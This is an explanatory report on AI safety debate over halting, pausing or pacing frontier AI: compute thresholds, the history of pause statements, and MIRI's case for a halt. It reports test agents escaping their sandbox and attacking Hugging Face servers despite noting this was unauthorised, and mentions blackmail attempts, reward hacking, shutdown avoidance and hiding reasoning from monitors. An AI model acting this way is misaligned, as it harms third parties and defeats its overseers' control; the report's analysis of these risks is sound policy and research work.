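# Should frontier AI development be restricted or halted? Positions in the AI safety community

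## What would be restricted, and what positions do people hold?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers did not intend. Many people in the field think a future system could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent. People in the field agree much less about what governments should do. Some want governments to stop companies from building more capable systems, some want companies to slow down, and some want them to continue at full speed under disclosure rules.

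The dispute is mostly about frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability yet reached. Few companies can build one. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

### How developers make a frontier model, and where a rule could apply

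Developers train frontier models on specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), in very large data centres. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that these chips come from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments a way to regulate them. Governments could license chip sales, require owners to report large data centres, or monitor how the chips are used. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) finds that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so rules for chip owners and rules for AI developers would apply to partly different firms.

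Developers next collect an enormous body of data, including text and images, and filter it. A government could require them to leave out dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons. That would make a model safer in one respect without slowing general progress much.

The developer then runs the data through a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. When the network makes a mistake, the training procedure slightly changes those strengths, which engineers call weights. This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so rules about computing power affect it most. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their physical security and cybersecurity, report large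 data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share their safety test results. A stricter law could forbid the run.

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge, which developers refine in post-training. They might train it further on specialised examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training needs far less computing power than pre-training, so it is harder to police from outside. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to models that use more computation on each answer.

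Finally, the developer connects the model to other software. An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer to pursue a goal with little supervision. The company can use the agent internally before offering anything to customers, and during this period a new model can start helping to build the next one. A rule that applies only to public release would not cover this internal use, so some proposals include a waiting period, a minimum time before a company may use a new model to develop its successors. Release is the last opportunity to intervene, and a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall them.

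MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes two further measures outside this sequence: restricting the publication of algorithmic improvements, which let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips, and steering key researchers towards safer work. Both would be more intrusive than counting chips because they would regulate what people may publish and work on.

### Measuring a training run

Rules about training runs usually rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Companies often keep the total secret. *Estimation*, a methods guide from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, explains how to infer it from hardware. The method multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each and by the time they ran, then scales the result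 down because chips in large training runs typically reach only 30 to 50 percent of peak speed.

Take an imaginary cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the peak speed of an H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Suppose the cluster runs for 73 days, or 6.3 million seconds, at 40 percent of peak:

100,000 chips × (1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) × 0.4 × (6.3 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

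That is about the figure Epoch AI gives for Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of.

The usual threshold for extra scrutiny is 10²⁶ FLOP, which the imaginary cluster would cross in about 15 days. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the computing power of the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site worked on one run at the same efficiency, it would cross the threshold in about a day.

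A compute threshold is attractive because it would affect very few developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argued in 2025 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. But any fixed threshold will cover more models over time. Grok-3 became the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

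A fixed threshold also misses some dangerous models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways a model below the threshold can become more dangerous than its training compute suggests. The model can use more computation on each answer. A developer can use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing power used for pre-training. So a threshold is a decent way to find the largest training runs but a poor measure of risk, and a government that relied on it would have to keep revising it.

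### Capabilities, alignment and self-improvement

People who want to restrict AI research rarely want to restrict all of it. They distinguish capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, from alignment research, which tries to get a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Designing a faster training algorithm is clearly capabilities research, but much work is both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, rewards a model for outputs that people prefer. It can make the model less likely to produce harmful text, and it also turns a base model that is awkward to use into a useful product.

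Safety research is even harder to separate from capabilities research when AI does the work. Carlsmith puts great weight on automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work of making later systems safe, because he thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow. But a system good enough for that job would presumably be good at capabilities research too, so anyone designing a halt has to decide whether to allow it to do alignment research. Carlsmith thinks this research is the main reason to buy time, but acknowledges that someone more worried about accidental breakthroughs could reasonably want to forbid it.

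Most of these people fear superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that surpasses humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including scientific, economic and military ones, so a program that is superhuman only at chess doesn't qualify.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, is one possible route there. Each generation may speed up the next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes it as a spectrum in a passage quoted by Eli Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. At the mild end, AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the far end, a model would build its successor with no human involvement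 or understanding, and the successor would do the same. AI cannot do that yet. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reported in September that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation. If so, a company could go through several rounds of improvement before a legislature finished debating one of them.

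### Who is in the AI safety community

The AI safety community is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers, about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, up from a total of 400 in 2022. The community includes research nonprofits such as MIRI and METR, which evaluates companies' models; campaign groups such as PauseAI; forecasting groups such as Lifland's AI Futures Project; and academics, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited scientists in AI.

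Others work on making models safer at Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. The statement has more signatories than the whole AI safety field had full-time workers a year earlier, though they include chief scientists and others whose main job is not safety.

Many people in the community therefore depend on income from companies whose conduct they judge. Some draw a salary and may own shares. Independent organisations are not entirely free of this dependence either. The Next Web notes that philanthropic funding for the field comes from the same handful of companies, whether as founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate donations. Anthropic (2026) has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards. More money is likely to follow, and Transformer's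 *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* examines the donations that staff expect to make from their shares.

Even if nobody issues instructions, donors who own part of an AI company may find it more natural to fund research that the company can use than a campaign to shut it down. It is hard to say how strong this effect is. Company employees do sometimes speak bluntly. In a comment on the July statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", but Gao's remedy was a coordinated slowdown, which would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

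### The positions

MIRI and PauseAI make the strictest demands. PauseAI wants development of advanced general-purpose AI to stop, eventually under a binding treaty, and thinks humanity should not build superintelligence without knowing how to keep it under control. It calls this a pause but gives no end date, so the demand is a halt in the sense used in the table below.

Much of the support for lighter regulation comes from outside the safety community. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by billionaires, planned to spend $125 million in 2026 on electing allies who support lighter regulation. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) says a federal AI framework could do some good, provided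 that it overrides state laws and so avoids a costly patchwork. Anthropic used to ask for fairly little. In January, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company saw transparency legislation as the right place to start. By November, its chief executive wanted much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require outside evaluators inside companies and limit the speed of development.

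| Position | What it asks for | Who holds it in 2026 | The belief it depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | A worldwide stop to all work that advances frontier capabilities, with no fixed end date | MIRI; PauseAI | Building superintelligence with anything like current methods would probably end in catastrophe |
| Conditional pause | Development continues, but stops if a model reaches a stated danger threshold or misses a safety standard | Carlsmith, who wants checks at each new level of capability | Evaluators can recognise the danger in time, and someone will then enforce the stop |
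| Pacing | Slower capability progress without a stop, for example through waiting periods | Amodei; many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want the tools for it | A modest amount of extra time, put to good use, would greatly reduce the risk |
| Transparency and liability rules only | Companies disclose risks and incidents and pay for harm they cause, with no limit on speed | Anthropic in January, as a starting point; Londono comes close, with support for a single light federal law | Publicity and the threat of lawsuits will make companies careful enough |
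| No restriction | No new limits on frontier development, or as few as possible | Leading the Future comes closest, though it campaigns for lighter rules and not for none | Restrictions would cost more in lost benefits than they would prevent in harm |

Some positions do not fit in one row. The July statement calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but it does not call on any company to slow down now (Fortune, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they did not want a pause. Amodei also belongs mainly under pacing. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he would let the government block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, which is a kind of conditional pause.

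Lifland's position falls between a halt and pacing. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, he would want development to resume, as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

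If a halt is not yet politically possible, MIRI's fallback is for governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development later. However, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises against smaller steps that merely keep the option of a shutdown open, because MIRI considers the situation already out of hand and doubts that it will become much clearer before it is too late. The halt MIRI wants would still allow a lot of AI, including narrow systems for biology and medicine.

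## How did calls to slow AI spread from a few researchers to company heads?

In late 2022, most people who feared an AI catastrophe were trying to make advanced AI safe, and few talked about delaying it. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, thought this was a mistake. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) described a community that had spent about fifteen years trying to design a benevolent superintelligence and had found it very hard, but still dismissed stopping the dangerous kind as too ambitious.

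### Why the community avoided the subject

Grace used "slowing down" broadly, to include cutting general funding for AI, moving researchers from riskier projects to safer ones, and halting a category of work until people had good reason to think it safe. Her first guess was that some of these were probably worth doing, and she wanted people to think about them properly before ruling them out.

She took three of the community's objections from the blogger Scott Alexander. A slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and its more careful companies, so reckless developers would build advanced AI first. An agreement to prevent that would need the whole world to cooperate, including some large and unfriendly countries. And campaigning against AI companies would mean turning on their employees, many of whom were friends and useful allies of safety researchers.

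Grace also suspected less respectable motives. Some people hoped AI would cure ageing in their own lifetimes, and some hated sounding like Luddites. The phrase "slow down AI" also made people think of sabotage or terrorism, so they quickly dropped the idea. She agreed with another writer that the topic was nearly taboo. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, which now campaigns for a halt, had worried that spreading fear about AI would alienate the top labs.

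Her main reply was that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Almost nobody pursues human cloning, even though countries never explicitly coordinated to avoid it. These cases show that restraint is possible, but they are weaker evidence about AI, since cloning never attracted nearly as much investment.

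Grace answered the arms-race objection with a small game. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Suppose that any building also brings a 50 percent chance of disaster, in which both players lose 10 units. The average payoffs to the first player are then:

| | Other player builds | Other player holds back |
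|---|---|---|
| First player builds | −6 | −1 |
| First player holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other have no reason to race. If the chance of disaster is low enough, the game becomes an ordinary arms race, in which building is always better. Grace acknowledged that she had made up the numbers. The game shows only that a race is not inevitable.

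As for betraying friends, she pointed out that many AI researchers were worried too. In surveys, the median researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10 percent. She therefore saw pushing for caution as a way of cooperating with them.

### Two statements in 2023

Three months later the argument spread beyond the community's blogs. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn helped found, published an open letter. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs did not agree to one quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent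 experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

The request for a pause was narrower than many people assumed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it did not apply to AI research in general or to systems already on the market. But the letter gave no way to measure whether one system was "more powerful" than another, and no plan for what to do if six months passed without adequate rules.

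Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the letter's more than 1,100 early signatories. Yoshua Bengio also signed (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*), and the total eventually reached 31,810. But OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter, and no leading developer paused.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a much shorter statement. Its *Statement on AI Risk* reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such fears and see how many others shared them.

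This time the heads of the leading companies signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. This text was easier for them to sign because it committed them to no particular action. Still, after May 2023 none of the three could easily dismiss extinction as a fringe worry. It took more than three years after they publicly accepted the danger for them to also accept a slower pace in public.

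Some supporters of AI safety came to regret the March letter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz refused to sign it because he thought it deeply flawed, but he was glad at the time that it existed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he calls that reaction a mistake. He thinks the letter weakened the better statement that followed, and that opponents spent years using it to mock anyone who raised the risk, as if everyone who did so had wanted a pause in 2023. Amodei, who now wants to slow down, also thinks a pause made little sense then.

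Over the next two years the warnings came mostly from individuals leaving their jobs. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risk. A year later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned amid disputes over safety. So did Jan Leike, who wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike then joined Anthropic, another frontier company.

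### A prohibition with two conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. They did not ask for limits on less capable AI.

The coalition was unusually broad. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a repost of the launch announcement, lists Bengio and Hinton alongside the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a papal adviser on AI and five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with Prince Harry. The announcement lists no head of a leading AI company.

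The number of signatures is uncertain. Mowshowitz saw 32,214 soon after the launch, and the Center for AI Safety later reported more than 50,000. The statement's website has displayed 71,390, and the institute's main site 134,015. These figures probably date from different times, but any of them would be higher than the 2023 letter's total.

Supporters and critics disagreed about how restrictive the proposal was. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The policy analyst Dean Ball thought it would go much further in practice. He argued that governments would have to create a global body with essentially unchecked power to enforce such a prohibition worldwide. He also asked how research could continue if a technology were forbidden until someone had shown it to be safe.

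Tegmark replied that campaigners were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had settled the definition of "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Tegmark's example shows that a demand can be reasonable before its details exist, but it does not resolve the difficulty Ball raised. Scientists might need to study systems close to superintelligence to learn whether it could be safe, and the signatories did not specify how close a developer could come.

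The statement and its launch announcement also define the AI in question differently. The statement describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the announcement requires superiority at only "most" cognitive tasks. A regulator using the announcement's definition would have to step in much earlier.

### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, an OpenAI test turned into a real attack on another company. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into software, and it ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Agents running mainly on one unreleased research model got out of the test environment and searched for the test's answers elsewhere, including on the servers of Hugging Face, whose website lets developers store and share code.

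OpenAI gives its account of the harm in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and login credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running on a second model copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents' actions did not improve their test scores. The incident also affected OpenAI's own research systems, but not its customers' data. OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and delayed frontier training runs. Amodei notes that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

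The attack was alarming mainly because of what the agents did unprompted and how long OpenAI took to notice. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but continued. One OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging forbidden messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were responsible.

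The episode involved far more agents than the first reports of two escaped models suggested, because a developer can run many agents on one model at the same time. METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

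For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved and reasoned. OpenAI published its own findings the same day as METR, 26 August. It called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that it might need to pace its models' capabilities so that safeguards could keep ahead of the risks.

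### The employees' statement

On 21 July, OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, and a week later employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement.

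The signatories started from the companies' belief that they might be close to automating AI research. If that happened, capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Each company and country faced strong pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the technical or legal means to slow everyone together. So the signatories asked the US government to help build those means. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing them without waiting for the government.

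The employees had asked for the ability to slow AI development later, but news coverage made the request sound stronger. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a reprinted CNN story, reported that they had urged the government to slow development. Altman went about as far as the employees did in a podcast interview released the day their statement appeared, saying "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt.

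### A resignation and an essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked on pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation.

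*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Coxon's post reached more than 100 million people overnight. Leike's resignation post in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views, and a similar warning from Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, had drawn about a million. Colleagues also backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

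Coxon asked little of governments. He mainly urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" instead of assuming that the work would happen anyway. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon proposed no law, named no project to shut down and offered no documents. That is a fair criticism of the post as whistleblowing, because it revealed no misconduct that a regulator could investigate. The criticism matters less for judging whether researchers inside the companies were frightened, and Hubinger's reply was better evidence on that question than the post.

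The size of the audience does not show that Coxon was right. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) points out that more senior people had been saying much the same since 2023. But by September 2026, many Americans had turned against data centres, and the Hugging Face attack had given them a concrete example of AI out of control. Lichtenberg also cites research on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true.

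Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday, 12 September, four days after Coxon's post. Anthropic had raised the idea of slowing or suspending development in June, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Now Amodei directly demanded a slowdown: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He also committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, the first step of a plan that called for coordination among companies and then among governments.

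His rivals responded within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the sequence:

- At about 11 a.m. Eastern time, Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right".
- At 12:30 p.m., Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier".
- At 7 p.m., Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details still needed work.

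Berkowitz presents Musk's reply as a shock because Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But Musk had asked for much more when he signed the 2023 letter.

These endorsements were brief, and only some came with a commitment. Altman promised to let in outside evaluators too. He said progress would still be rapid under pacing but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety checks take time and money. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the general direction but made no commitment. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the companies only wanted rules that favoured them.

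Not every company head agreed, either. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), even though his chief scientist had signed the July statement. OpenAI's support lasted beyond the weekend. In early December, Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) still listed the company among those wanting to pace.

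### Pause, prohibit or pace

It is easy to read these appeals as one demand that gradually gained support. Their wording shows that people were agreeing to different things.

| Call | Who should act | What they should do | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | All AI labs, or governments if the labs failed to | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
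| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nobody in particular | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | No end stated |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody named, though only governments could enforce it | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | The US government | Support work on tools for pacing automated AI development | No end stated |
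| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Frontier companies, with help from governments | Improve capabilities more slowly | No end stated |

If granted, these requests would have different immediate effects on a company about to train a somewhat better model. The March 2023 letter would have required the company to wait if the new model was more powerful than GPT-4. The employees' statement would allow it to go ahead, since the tools for slowing it would not exist yet. Amodei's plan would also allow it to go ahead, but the company would have to spend longer on safety work and let outsiders check the results.

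The superintelligence statement is harder to apply. Mowshowitz, who signed it, reads it as a ban on any project with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. Such a ban would not have restricted ordinary development in 2025, but it becomes more restrictive as models improve. If AI systems came close to designing their own successors, it could stop every frontier company at once.

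Company heads agreed in May 2023 that the danger was real, and several agreed in September 2026 that development should be slower, but they did not adopt the position of the 2023 letter. The July request is hard to place between these two positions because tools for pacing would be useful to people with very different aims. A government that could verify a modest slowdown would also have much of what it needed to enforce a halt.

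## Why do some safety organisations want development halted?

MIRI has made the fullest case for a halt. Its staff set it out in *The Problem*, and co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares retold it for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares expect every human being to die if anyone builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods and understanding. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

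The case has five premises, and critics attack different ones.

### Premise 1: AI will not stop at the human level

MIRI doubts that AI progress will stall for long near the level of the best human scientists. In the board game Go, for example, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. MIRI also argues that AI systems may learn to improve themselves, and that their hardware has advantages over the brain. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a developer can often enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain.

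Go is a favourable example because a program can tell for certain who won. Most work has no such score. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that he thinks the largest uncertainty about timing is whether models will stay much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at "fuzzy" ones that need judgement and long-term planning. If people cannot judge superhuman work, they may not be able to train a model to produce it.

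Irving still expects developers to overcome this by trial and error. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he recalls that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, once looked superhuman when it played against versions of itself, then lost badly to a human. The developers changed something and it went on to win. In his view, a model's weaknesses eventually become apparent, so companies can keep correcting this kind of failure.

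AI models were still uneven in June 2026. Irving found them extremely good at software engineering, where developers can often test a program by running it. But when models argued back and forth, their accuracy dropped sharply after a few turns. Their skill at programming therefore doesn't show how far AI will progress on fuzzy tasks.

### Premise 2: A superintelligence would pursue goals

MIRI says a system has a goal if it keeps steering towards a particular outcome, whatever gets in the way, even if it has no feelings. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which plans ahead, adapts when its opponent blocks a plan and never goes easy on anyone. Companies want AI that can finish long projects, which repeatedly run into obstacles, so MIRI expects developers to train this persistence into their models whether or not they think of it as a goal.

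In a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, the mathematician Timothy Gowers argued that an AI could not want to kill people unless it had wants. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, now says his old arguments are ones that people think of before they have read the standard replies. He found the book better than he had expected but is still very unsure how worried to be. The Stockfish example answers his old objection if "want" describes only how a system behaves.

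Rohin Shah, a former colleague of Irving's at Google DeepMind, has a more technical reason to worry less. He expects companies to train models mostly on tasks that last a week, or at most a month. Taking over the world would take longer, so he argues that training would never reward it. Irving calls this "a completely wrong argument" because a model that can plan and recover from mistakes over a week could spend one week writing a plan for several years, then carry it out in week-long pieces. He accepts that poor long-term planning might still stop such a model.

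The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed some of this persistence, but their apparent aim, a better test score, was much narrower than a plan for the whole world.

### Premise 3: The goals would be wrong

Engineers write the procedure that trains a neural network, not the network itself. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI as "grown, not crafted". The finished model is billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them what its goals are. MIRI separates the problem of choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue, called outer alignment, from the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system at all, called inner alignment. It considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem.

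The book's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, a sex drive and a hunger for status. These went along with having children until people invented junk food and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a chatbot, Mink, whose developers train it to keep users engaged. Once superintelligent, Mink might prefer artificial chat partners to people, or meaningless strings of text that trigger its sense of engagement more strongly than any conversation. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares handle this step remarkably well.

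Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate human work, disagrees in an essay that S.K., a commenter on the forum LessWrong, reposted with critical notes. Mechanize points out that evolution could adjust only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection directly. That makes it more like a child's learning, and children tend to absorb what they are taught. Someone raised where everybody thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will probably think so too. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, adds that no engineer was there to pause evolution, test the results and change course.

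These differences weaken the analogy, but they do not show that training gives developers what they want. Evidence on that has to come from how models behave. The book's online supplement lists cases such as Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Mechanize replies that these vices are rare, and human rather than alien. S.K. finds little comfort in their being human, since people with ordinary human drives supported the Nazis.

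Mechanize's more serious charge is that nothing could prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong, because they take a model's bad behaviour as evidence of alien goals and attribute its good behaviour to training that makes it sound friendly. By that logic, Mechanize writes, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The complaint is fair about friendly conversation, which both theories predict. But the analogy is limited, because people have long experience of colleagues and none of superintelligence.

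Other observations can distinguish between the theories. If developers could reliably give models the goals they wanted, serious efforts to stop cheating should succeed. Irving says companies have tried very hard to stop reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, but that the models they sell still do it.

He also saw good behaviour fail to carry over to a new task at DeepMind in about 2022. His team had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist, but when they taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. He admits that later models generalise better. His examples show that training is imprecise, but they don't show whether such errors would be deadly in a more capable system.

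### Premise 4: A conflict of aims would kill everyone

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, which people in the field call instrumental convergence. A system that pursues a goal has reason to avoid being switched off, for example, because that would make it less likely to succeed. MIRI describes several ways in which such behaviour could kill people, none of which requires malice. A superintelligence might use the matter and energy that humans need to live, or kill humans because they could build a rival. Its factories might also multiply so fast that their waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months.

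Showing that an AI would seek power does not show that it would kill everyone. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* states that a wide variety of goals must also lead to strategies that kill all humans, given the opportunity. Some optimists reply that a superintelligence would keep people alive to trade with, since under the economic law of comparative advantage even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade. MIRI answers that the law does not protect a weaker party when the stronger one would gain more by overpowering it, just as people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars.

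MIRI argues that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. It imagines the superintelligence as at least equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than normal. In one week, they would do 10,000 weeks of thinking, or about 192 years. MIRI accepts that experiments would not speed up as much, but expects fast thinkers to find ways to need fewer of them.

Kraus objects that "intelligence is not the same as power". In the book's story, a fictional AI called Sable steals its own weights and starts a pandemic. Better security at AI companies and biology labs could make both harder, and cheap models could watch a more capable one for signs of scheming. By then there might also be billions of other AI agents with reasons to stop any one system from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to steer those agents either, so the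 agents might collude. That reply assumes the previous premise, and if alignment works even moderately well, Kraus's defences look much stronger.

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an essay from October in which Irving says he thinks four kinds of skill would be enough for AI to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding thoughts from humans, and planning and coordination between agents. The July attack showed that OpenAI's agents already had some skill at hacking and coordination, but it did not show that they had nearly enough to kill everyone.

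### Premise 5: There would be no second try

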